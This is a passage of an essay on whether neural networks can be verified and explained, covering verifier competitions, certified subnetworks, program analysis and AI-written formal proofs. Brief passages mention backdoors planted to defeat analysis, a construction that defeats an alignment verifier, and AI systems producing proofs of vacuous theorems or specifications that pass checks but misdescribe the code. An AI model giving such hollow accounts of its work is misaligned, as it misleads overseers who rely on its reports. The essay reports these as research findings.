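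Fortnow takes an optimistic view of this record. In an October 2025 post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow recalled a cartoon from a 1979 textbook in which an employee tells the boss that he can't find a fast algorithm, but neither can all these famous people. The moral used to be to give up on a problem after proving it NP-complete. Fortnow now treats such a proof as a starting point for trying other approaches, because good tools exist for many practical instances of satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow adds that we are running out of real-world problems for which we would still need P = NP, apart from breaking codes.

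The precedent from chip design is encouraging, but it may not apply to trained networks. Chip designs plausibly give easy formulas because people build chips from modules, each with few connections to the rest. Nobody lays out a trained network's weights this way, so researchers have to find out whether the weights have a structure that an algorithm can exploit.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

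The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, says that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. *k-SAT* is the same problem with k variables in each clause. According to Computational Complexity, the algorithm with which OpenAI refuted the hypothesis solves k-SAT, for every fixed k, in time

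> (n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

where m is the number of clauses and each O stands for an unspecified constant factor. The first part is a polynomial. The second is eventually smaller than 2^(cn) for every c > 0, because log log n grows more slowly than √(log n). The algorithm also counts the solutions. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found ten days before OpenAI's announcement, without human input.

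Theorists had used the hypothesis to derive many lower bounds for other problems, and these bounds have now lost that support. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm could find a clique of k vertices in a graph with n vertices in time f(k) · n^(o(k)), so the exponent of n would have to grow in proportion to k. Fortnow points out that such bounds may still be true for other reasons.

This affects the results on searching for subnetworks, some of which use W[1]-hardness. A fixed-parameter algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would give one for clique, which would have contradicted ETH. That was an important reason to believe that W[1]-hard problems are intractable, and it no longer applies. The belief may still be right, because nobody has found a fixed-parameter algorithm for clique. The W[1]-hardness theorem of Adolfi and colleagues still holds, but it is now weaker evidence that searching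 for a small subnetwork must be slow.

P versus NP remains open, so the results that assume only that P ≠ NP are unaffected. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up every NP-complete problem. The best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps, and Fortnow explains that translating this problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new method to help.

Questions about neural networks have the same problem, because the usual translation adds a variable for every gate. A model with ten billion weights that processes 1,000 tokens would need close to 10¹⁷ variables. Unless the unspecified constant is extremely small, the new algorithm would take more than 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ steps, far more than trying all 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ inputs would take.

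The algorithm has no practical effect on formulas either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters that a formula must have at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits, before the method differs from trying every assignment. For a simpler version of the algorithm, the threshold is 2 to the power of 10¹⁰ variables. No computer could store such a formula. Fortnow considered whether some version of the algorithm might help in practice and concluded that "it will never beat CDCL".

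A famous hardness conjecture has therefore turned out to be false without making any formula easier to solve. Hardness theorems can be just as uninformative about inputs of a given size. An exponential algorithm that takes 1.001ⁿ steps needs only about 22,000 steps when n is 10,000, while a polynomial algorithm that takes n⁵⁰ steps is useless even when n is 100. Finding out how long it takes to analyse a network with a given number of weights requires running the analysis.

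### How verifiers avoid checking every case

People have been trying to verify trained networks for about a decade. A *network verifier* takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. It searches for either a proof that the condition holds for every input in the set or a counterexample. The property most often checked is *local robustness*, which means that no small change to a given input, such as a slight change in the colour of every pixel, alters the network's classification.

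A toy example illustrates the main techniques. Let a network have one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

> y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

and suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges shows only that y is at most 2. The verifier can now split the problem in two. If x is at least 0, the second term is 0 and y is at most 1, and if x is at most 0, the same is true because the first term is 0. This method is called *branch and bound*. It always works for ReLU networks in principle, but every split can double the number of cases.

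A better bound can make the split unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, which proves the claim in one step. The most successful verifiers calculate linear bounds of this kind for the whole network and split only where the bounds are too loose. Their running time therefore depends on how many splits they still need, which worst-case theorems don't predict for a trained network.

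### Results of the 2026 verification competition

Developers of verifiers have competed every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with the AI coding tool Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108.

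| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Questions | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Random 3-SAT formulas written as networks | up to 35,000 | 2–100 | 100 | 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 36 |
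| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

When researchers first posed the questions about the collision-avoidance networks in 2017, answers took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers answered all 186 questions with a time limit of 116 seconds per question.

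The 3-SAT networks are close relatives of those in the NP-hardness proofs, including the extra units that reject inputs other than 0 and 1. Edoardo Manino generated them from random formulas with up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable, half of them satisfiable. Four verifiers solved all 100 instances. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ assignments, too many for the verifiers to have tried each one. But a modern SAT solver would also solve formulas of this size easily, so the result shows only that a worst-case construction can be easy at small sizes.

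A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, but settled only 123 of the 200 questions about transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. This is partly because some of the VGG-16 questions involve changing only a single pixel, and partly because attention multiplies internal values together and applies softmax to them, which makes tight bounds harder to calculate. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but the organisers marked ten of its answers on other networks as wrong. The transformer questions are also a weak test for false proofs, because their designers had removed images for which they could find counterexamples.

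The percentages also depend on how the designers chose the questions. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they left out images that a basic bound calculation could already verify, so verifiers can handle a higher share of all test images than the table shows.

### Subnetworks with proofs

Verifiers can also check claims about mechanisms. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used α,β-CROWN to search for subnetworks that provably agree with the whole network on infinitely many inputs. They define two guarantees:

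- With *input robustness*, the subnetwork's output stays within a fixed tolerance of the network's output for every input in a neighbourhood, while the deleted parts keep a constant value such as zero.
- With *patching robustness*, the outputs stay equally close on given inputs while the deleted parts take any values that they could have on some input in a neighbourhood.

To check input robustness, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the subnetwork into one network with a shared input, and use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than the tolerance. The search then goes through the components one by one and deletes each one whose removal preserves the guarantee. They compared this with the usual method, which runs the same search but tests agreement only on sampled inputs. The components are single units for MNIST and convolutional filters (groups of units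 that detect the same pattern across an image) for the other three datasets. Times and sizes are averages over 100 runs.

| Dataset | Sampling: time | Sampling: components | Sampling: robust | Proof: time | Proof: components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
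| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

Most of the subnetworks found by sampling failed somewhere in the neighbourhood. All those found with proofs hold throughout it by construction and are only slightly larger, but the search takes thousands of times as long. For patching robustness, the search with proofs took between 3 minutes for TaxiNet and 90 minutes for CIFAR-10. Between a third and two thirds of the subnetworks from standard methods passed the same test.

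A search that deletes one component at a time can stop before it reaches a minimal subnetwork. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components to a faithful subnetwork never makes it unfaithful. They show that this holds if the subnetwork must have both guarantees, if the neighbourhood used for patching includes the one used for inputs, and if the deleted parts can take every combination of their individually possible values. The last requirement is hard to meet, since the values inside a network usually depend on one another. If all three requirements are met, finding a minimal subnetwork takes only one check per component, though each check may be NP-hard.

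Finding the smallest faithful subnetwork is harder, and Hadad and colleagues approach it through *blocking sets*. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful subnetwork must include at least one. The smallest selection that includes a component from every blocking set is therefore the smallest faithful subnetwork. Finding this selection is a classic NP-complete problem, but modern solvers often handle it well. Hadad and colleagues looked only for blocking sets of up to three components, which gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful subnetwork. In some runs the one-by-one search had already reached this limit, so its subnetwork was provably as small as possible, even though the general problem is NP-complete.

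The method works on small image classifiers, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still too limited for state-of-the-art models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends proofs about internal mechanisms to GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million weights. Its method certifies that an observation about attention on one input holds for all inputs in a small neighbourhood, and takes about a second per sample. The certificates cover attention in the first two of the model's twelve layers, and the tests used only five samples.

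### Evidence that trained networks are regular

If trained networks are easier than the worst case, this is presumably because training gives them some regular structure. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued for this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the units in one open language model have a single main job, counting each unit's positive and negative activations separately. The standard view is that a typical unit responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported a related finding, that a unit rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, similarly describes the multilayer perceptrons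 inside transformers as fairly sparse and already tractable, but expects attention to need different tools.

A network would be easier to read if each unit had a single role, but questions about all its inputs could still be hard to answer, as they are for networks that encode 3-SAT formulas. The difficulty of such questions depends on how the units interact.

One benchmark in the competition, which uses a tool called ReluSplitter, provides some evidence about interactions. A unit is *stable* on a set of inputs if it stays at zero for all or none of them, and a verifier never has to split on a stable unit. ReluSplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with fewer stable units, which makes its properties harder to verify. So trained networks are manageable partly because of how they happen to compute their functions, and someone could remove this advantage without changing any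 output. According to Ladner and colleagues, the two best verifiers still settled all 120 questions in this benchmark.

Networks can also be trained to be easier to verify. *Certified training* does this by penalising a network when a verifier's bounds on its outputs are loose. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about them, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It ran out of time on only 5% of them. But the networks were less accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the two trained to withstand larger changes to the image classified only about 57% of unaltered test images correctly, whereas ordinary networks exceed 95%.

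### Why the successes may not carry over

One can accept all these results and still doubt that they will extend to large language models, most obviously because of scale. GPT-3, released in 2020, has more than a thousand times as many weights as VGG-16, the largest network in the competition. The competition grew from 16 benchmarks in the main track in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 24 in 2026, but VGG-16 has been its largest network since 2022.

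The benchmarks include few language tasks. One benchmark covers tasks such as detecting when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes these numbers as input, which has about 4,000 weights, and not the language model itself.

The properties are also narrow. A proof of local robustness covers the immediate surroundings of one image, and even millions of such proofs would cover a negligible part of all possible images. Some benchmarks do cover every permitted input. In one, a network must certify that a control system stays safe starting from every possible state, and three verifiers settled all 12 questions. But these networks have at most six inputs and a few thousand weights, while an exhaustive explanation of a language model would have to cover every text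 it can read. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try every text up to the maximum length. It concludes that practical verification will need sets of texts with a compact description, such as all texts that match a pattern. This lower bound doesn't apply to verifiers that read the weights, but the hardness theorems do. This is why, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, the verifiers that scale to large networks usually give up completeness. They never certify a false property, but they fail to prove some true ones.

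Even the existing proofs can be wrong. The organisers penalised eight of the thirteen verifiers for at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, and the winner had one. Most of the errors came from an unfinished tool with a bug, but verifiers don't yet have to supply proofs that another program can check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal.

Pessimists object that training rewards accurate outputs, so a readable mechanism is at best a by-product. Regularity may decline as models learn more complicated tasks. Even if a capable network is perfectly regular, some questions about it can be hard to answer. For example, a network might learn to multiply two 1,000-bit numbers exactly, using the method taught in school. Its mechanism would be easy to understand, but finding inputs other than 1 that produce a given output would mean factoring a large number. A network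 that evaluates logical formulas raises the same kind of problem, because finding values that make a formula true can be hard even when checking them is easy. Some questions about capable models may therefore be intractable however cleanly training organises the weights.

### Measurements that would settle more

The most direct test is to train networks of increasing size on the same task, ask the same questions about each, and count the cases into which a verifier has to split the problem. Worst-case hardness is the main obstacle if the count doubles with every few additional units, but not if it rises in proportion to size. Kaulen's experiment gives a first hint, although it includes only an ordinary and a wider version of each network, which is too few to show a trend. Widening the network raised the share of unanswered questions from 6.6% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10 with small changes to the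 image, and from 2.4% to 4.0% on TinyImageNet, but made no difference on CIFAR-10 with larger changes.

Comparing trained networks with untrained ones would isolate the effect of training. Shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained network would preserve its size and the range of its weights but destroy anything it has learned. If verifiers need far fewer splits for the original than for the shuffled copies, training creates structure that they can exploit. Networks rewritten by ReluSplitter would provide a second comparison, because they keep the learned function but compute it in a way that is somewhat less convenient for verifiers.

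Researchers could also widen the set of inputs step by step, from the neighbourhood of one input towards everything the network may receive, and record where the proofs start to fail. For mechanistic claims, they could repeat Hadad and colleagues' comparison of sampling and proof on larger models. If provable subnetworks remain only slightly larger than sampled ones, exact mechanisms exist and the problem is the computation needed to find them, but if they grow to include most of the network, the network has no small mechanism for that behaviour. Researchers could test Cammarata's estimate by searching for texts on which a unit departs from its supposed function, instead of checking only typical texts, and by repeating the count on models of several sizes.

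## How program analysis has worked despite undecidability

Rice's theorem applies most directly to ordinary software. Languages such as C and Python are Turing-complete if we ignore the finite memory of real computers. The theorem and its proof therefore rule out a perfect bug-finder, such as a tool that halts on every program, reports every possible division by zero and never raises a false alarm. Yet programmers have relied on automatic analysis for decades, and engineers have proved that some large programs are free of whole categories of error, using methods that all fall short of a perfect bug-finder in some way.

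### Analysers that allow false alarms

An analyser can halt on every program and miss no errors of a given kind if it may sometimes warn about errors that can't happen. *Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is a systematic way to build such analysers. The analyser works through a program with a description of all possible inputs at once, instead of running it on one input at a time. In the simplest version, the description gives each variable an interval, from the lowest value it might have to the highest. Each arithmetic operation has a counterpart for intervals. For example, if x is between 0 and 10 and y is between 2 and 3, then x − y is between −3 and 8.

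Suppose we want to know whether the following five-line program can ever divide by zero, when its input x is a whole number from 0 to 10:

| Line | What the analyser works out | What can really happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. read x | x is from 0 to 10 | x is from 0 to 10 |
| 2. a = 100 / (x + 1) | x + 1 is from 1 to 11, so the division is safe | The division is safe |
| 3. y = x | y is from 0 to 10 | y equals x |
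| 4. z = x − y + 1 | z is from −9 to 11 | z is always 1 |
| 5. b = 100 / z | z might be 0, so the analyser raises an alarm | The division is safe |

The analyser has proved that line 2 is safe for every input. Its alarm about line 5 is false. It stored separate intervals for x and y, which don't record that the two are equal, so it allowed for the impossible case in which x is 0 and y is 10. Such mistakes only make intervals too wide. Each interval still contains every value its variable can have, so the analyser never misses a division by zero.

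Loops can keep an analyser running forever. If a program starts with n = 0 and adds 1 to n on every pass through a loop, the interval for n grows from 0–1 to 0–2 to 0–3 and so on. To prevent this, the analyser replaces the growing limit with infinity after a few passes. The interval from 0 to infinity doesn't change on the next pass, so the analysis stops, even if the program doesn't. This step, called *widening*, lets the analyser avoid the halting problem, but it is also a common source of false alarms.

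A more detailed analysis can remove particular false alarms. If the analyser also keeps bounds on the difference between each pair of variables, it finds that x − y is 0 and accepts line 5, though this takes more computation. No series of refinements can remove the false alarms for every program, but an analyser's builders can remove the ones that arise in the programs they care about. The Cousots and their colleagues did this with Astrée, an analyser they adapted to the style of code that controls aircraft. In 2003 Astrée proved in under an hour and a half, with no false alarms, that the 132,000 lines of C in the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software contain no division by zero, overflow or similar error. Network verifiers use the same approach to calculate bounds on a network's outputs.

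Testing errs in the opposite direction. A *fuzzer* runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and reports any that crash it. Every reported crash is real, but the fuzzer can't show that no other input would cause one.

### Disassembly and virus detection

Some tools make both kinds of mistake and are useful anyway. A compiled program is a string of bytes, some of which are instructions and some data, such as text or tables of numbers. A *disassembler* turns the instructions into readable form, so it has to distinguish them from the data. In 1980 Nigel Horspool and Nenad Marovac pointed out that no algorithm can always do so, by the usual reduction from the halting problem. A program can run any Turing machine M on an input w and then jump to a certain address, so the bytes at that address are instructions only if M halts on w.

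People still disassemble programs every day. The simplest method decodes the bytes in order. This can go wrong on Intel processors, whose instructions vary in length. For example, the two bytes EB 01 mean "skip the next byte". If the skipped byte is E8, the simple method takes it for the start of a five-byte instruction and misreads the four bytes after it. A better method starts where the program starts and follows its jumps, so it never decodes the skipped byte. It fails when the program calculates a jump's address while running. Modern disassemblers combine both methods with knowledge of the patterns that common compilers produce, and let the user correct the result. They work well on most software because it comes from a small number of compilers that aren't designed to make disassembly difficult. People who write malicious software insert misleading bytes to make it harder.

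Fred Cohen, whose research in the 1980s established the theory of computer viruses, proved that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it is a virus. He defined a virus as a program that can alter other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. His proof uses a program that spreads only if the detector classifies it as harmless. Melo and colleagues later used the same technique against a verifier of alignment.

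Limiting the length of the virus makes the problem decidable, but it may still be intractable, as with the step from Turing machines to finite circuits. In 2003 Diomidis Spinellis proved that reliably identifying mutating viruses of bounded length is NP-complete. He described a strain whose copies a detector could recognise reliably only if it could also solve satisfiability problems.

Antivirus software has been a large business throughout. Scanners look for byte patterns from known viruses, run suspicious programs briefly in an isolated environment, and watch for typical behaviour such as rewriting many files. They miss some new viruses and sometimes block harmless programs. Virus writers also respond to each improvement, a problem compiler developers don't have, and Spinellis expected scanning to become harder as mutation techniques matured. So in both compiling and virus detection, the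 practical difficulty has depended less on undecidability than on whether someone is trying to defeat the tool. Neural networks aren't normally trained to defeat analysis, but a person who plants hidden behaviour in one is trying to defeat it.

### Languages that exclude the hard cases

Another approach is to restrict programmers to programs that a checker can handle. The type checker of a language such as Java rejects a program that stores text in a variable meant for numbers, even if the faulty line would never run. Whether a line would ever run is undecidable in general, so the checker doesn't test for this.

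The Linux operating system applies a stricter check to small programs, written for a system called eBPF, that users load into its core, where an endless loop could freeze the whole computer. A checker examines each program first and rejects it unless it can establish that the program will stop and use only allowed memory. Until 2019 it rejected every program with a loop. Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed similar rules for critical software in 2006, which forbid functions that call themselves and require every loop to have a fixed limit that a tool can check.

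Programs that follow such rules always halt, but other questions about them may still be undecidable, as Rice showed for the primitive recursive functions. A language designer therefore has to choose restrictions to suit a particular question. If the number of possible states is also limited, as in the design of a chip's memory system, a *model checker* can sometimes explore all of them.

Like Coq's type checker, these checkers reject some programs that would have worked, but programmers can usually rewrite those programs without losing anything they need.

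### Proofs about one program

We can also write an ordinary program and prove a theorem about that program alone. Suppose a program takes a whole number n ≥ 0 and sets s and i to 0. While i is less than n, it adds 1 to i and then adds the new i to s. We want to prove that it always stops with s = n(n + 1)/2.

The key is a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. Here the invariant is that s = i(i + 1)/2 and i is at most n. At the start, both sides of the equation are 0. If the equation holds before a pass, that pass changes s to

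> i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2

which is what the invariant requires for the new value of i. The loop must stop, because n − i falls by 1 on every pass, and when it stops, i equals n. A few lines of reasoning have covered infinitely many inputs without running the program on any of them.

No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every correct program, but an algorithm can check a proof once someone has written it. Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, uses an automatic solver to fill in much of the reasoning. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), users often still have to supply invariants and similar hints when the solver gets stuck, which requires knowledge of logic that most developers lack.

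This work used to take enormous effort for large programs. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. It has a machine-checked proof of functional correctness, which means that the code does exactly what its specification says for every input (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines for every line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler. Engineers left most other software unverified because proofs took so much work, not because they had run into undecidable questions.

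Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to change the economics of program verification. A model that writes proofs can make any number of mistakes, because a small, reliable program rejects the invalid proofs and the model can try again.

### The AI-written proofs of late 2026

Within a year, AI systems were writing proofs on a scale that no human team had attempted. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes widely used software. For each library, OSS-Fuzz has one or more entry points, small test programs that pass a generated input to the library's functions. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into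 theorems stating that the program doesn't crash on any input under 64 MB, whereas a fuzzer establishes this only for the inputs it tried.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), "no crash" means that the program exits normally, without a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The proofs cover the compiled machine code, so they would also reveal errors that the compiler introduced. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that they total about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq (formerly Coq). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. For example,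 in a library for reading XML files, certain inputs could cause a write past the end of a block of memory.

The theorems hold for a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, with a simple version of the standard C library called musl. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different version, glibc. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder that makes verification. The musl function that compares two pieces of text compiles to 14 instructions for RISC-V. The glibc equivalent that Leip's team worked on has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it for speed on one family of processors. As with the networks that ReluSplitter rewrites, the difficulty of a proof depends on how a program computes its results as well as on what they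 are.

Leip's team proved a security property of a complete x86 program with glibc, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Their theorem assumes, among other things, a specific processor model, that requests to the operating system for memory never fail, and that there is no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up.

In November, Google DeepMind went beyond proving the absence of crashes and verified security guarantees of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). These guarantees include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes safe again some time after a theft. One AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance. Other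 agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if the checker for the proof language Lean confirmed that it established the approved specification.

The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, although the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives only "over three million". A reader who trusts Lean has to examine about 26,000 lines, roughly one for every 250 lines of proof. These contain the specifications and a description of how the processor executes instructions. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one conversations, not the whole of libsignal.

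A question about all inputs under 64 MB is decidable in principle by trying every input, as is a question about a single forward pass. But there are more than 10 to the power of 150 million such inputs, far more than the 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens that a language model might receive. Claude's proofs can't have tried them all, so they must use structure in the programs. For example, when a program copies a file into memory one byte at a time, the invariant "the current position is inside the block" covers files of every size. For both programs and networks, the number of possible inputs matters less than whether the system treats large groups of them alike and whether anyone can find out how it treats them.

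### Valid proofs of useless theorems

As proofs have become easier to produce, checking what they prove has become more important. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate the functions of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean and prove something about each of them. In their first attempt, every proof was correct, but fewer than half of the functions that a reviewer checked had a proof worth keeping. A typical theorem was that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which is true even of a function that always crashes.

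For every proof, Andrews and Zhang's reviewing agents now check whether a broken version of the function could also pass. By November 2026 the agents had accepted work on 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, and the project had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs let ordinary code crash Python or corrupt its memory.

A theorem can also be empty because its assumptions can't be satisfied. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI system had to formalise a deliberately wrong calculation, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false statement became provable. They conclude that the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to choosing the right specification and the right model of the program.

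### How far the analogy extends to networks

These successes show that undecidability or worst-case hardness does not always prevent people from establishing what complicated programs do. They are weaker evidence that people will do the same for trained networks, which differ from programs in several relevant ways.

Networks are in some ways easier to analyse than ordinary programs. A forward pass has no loops of unknown length, no memory to corrupt and only a few kinds of operation. Proving the absence of crashes took 180 million lines for 123 libraries, but a forward pass is almost guaranteed not to crash if the software that runs it is correct. For networks, the difficult question is whether the outputs are right.

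That requires a definition of "right". Signal's designers had worked out what their protocol should guarantee before any AI system tried to prove it, and the OSS-Fuzz tests already existed. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that even for ordinary software, people can verify only particular properties, and that the parts closest to users often have no clear notion of correctness. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula. The same is true of most of what a language model does. Nobody has a formal definition of a helpful answer or a fair summary, so there is no theorem to prove. Narrower properties, such as never revealing a certain password, are easier to state.

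Programs also consist of parts with known jobs. Once someone has proved that a function compares two pieces of text correctly, anyone proving something about a program that calls it can use that result without examining the function again. A compiler keeps most of the source code's structure, including its loops and many of its functions, so these parts remain in the machine code that the proofs of 2026 are about, even though machine code is almost as unreadable as a list of weights. The source code of all these libraries is also public. Some evidence suggests that the units of a trained network have fairly distinct roles, but the network has no source code, so researchers have to discover any larger parts, which may not have clean boundaries.

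Another advantage of software is that people can change it. In hundreds of cases, the theorem that Claude was trying to prove was false until someone fixed a bug. Such a fix changes a few lines and usually leaves the rest of the proof intact. Retraining a network to remove one error can change millions of weights, so earlier proofs about the network may no longer hold. Certified training is the closest equivalent to rewriting a program until a checker accepts it, and so far it makes networks less accurate. For many properties that people care about, retraining may never be enough. For example, no one can prove that an image classifier is always right if it is right only 99% of the time.

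Finally, a proof that a program never crashes doesn't explain everything the program does. A program that reads a file and ignores it never crashes either, so someone could understand the theorem about the XML library without learning that the library reads XML. Proofs may even replace understanding. Gavran (2026) observes in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that engineers are turning to verification partly because AI agents now write programs that the engineers don't fully understand. A proof can give them good reason to trust such a program without helping them understand it any better.

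The proof about seL4 comes closer to an exhaustive explanation, because its specification describes what the kernel does on every input. But people wrote that specification, whereas someone would have to discover the one for a trained network. AI systems can't yet do this reliably even for ordinary software. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database that uses the well-known Raft algorithm, it essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper. The answer passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same benchmark, descriptions by leading models scored close to 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real system. An AI system that explains networks could make the same mistake by describing the textbook method for a task instead of the one the network learned. Running the description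 and the network on the same inputs would expose many such errors. Andrews and Zhang compare CPython with a copy of it in this way, using at least 50,000 inputs per function, and they still found proofs that were valid for the copy but wrong about the real program. In one case, the copy didn't account for the computer running out of memory.

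## Deciding properties and explaining a network

A table of a trained network's outputs on every permitted input would settle every semantic question about the network, but it would not explain the network. For example, a network might read ten numbers and report whether they are the numbers from 1 to 10 in some order. It could sort the numbers and compare the result with 1, 2, …, 10, or it could look for duplicates, and the table would be the same either way. The table would also be little help to an engineer who wanted to repair the network, because it contains nothing about the weights.

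Conversely, someone can understand every rule of a universal Turing machine without being able to predict whether it will halt. Answering questions about a system is therefore different from explaining it, and a theorem that limits one may not limit the other.

### Four aims of explanation

People who ask for an explanation of a network may have any of four aims in mind. Each is too weak on its own, because there is a trivial way to achieve it:

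| Aim | A trivial way to achieve it | Results that restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer to any question asked | A table of all inputs and outputs | Rice's theorem if memory is unlimited, NP-hardness and similar results if it is finite |
| A description shorter than the weights | A compressed copy of the weights | Limits on the shortest description |
| An account of the mechanism | A list of every operation in the network | Hardness of finding small subnetworks, obfuscation |
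| An account that a person can follow | A one-sentence summary that is often wrong | None directly, though limits on length matter if the account must be exact |

A description of a network can be very short and still tell people almost nothing about how it works. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of networks. Its overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games without any training data. A short program with the rules of the games and the training method, together with a random seed, determines all of AlphaZero's weights. But to learn from this program how AlphaZero plays, someone would have to repeat the training.

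No theorem directly limits what a person can understand, because nobody has defined that mathematically. Theorists usually study the length of an explanation instead. People can't read or remember an extremely long explanation, so an understandable one has to be fairly short, although a short one may still be incomprehensible.

### The shortest description

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a typical string of a million random bits has a complexity of about a million. The choice of programming language matters little, because a translator between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits. For a network that computes a function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. K(f) can't be much more than the total length of the weights, since one such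 program consists of the weights and a short piece of code that runs the network, but it may be far less.

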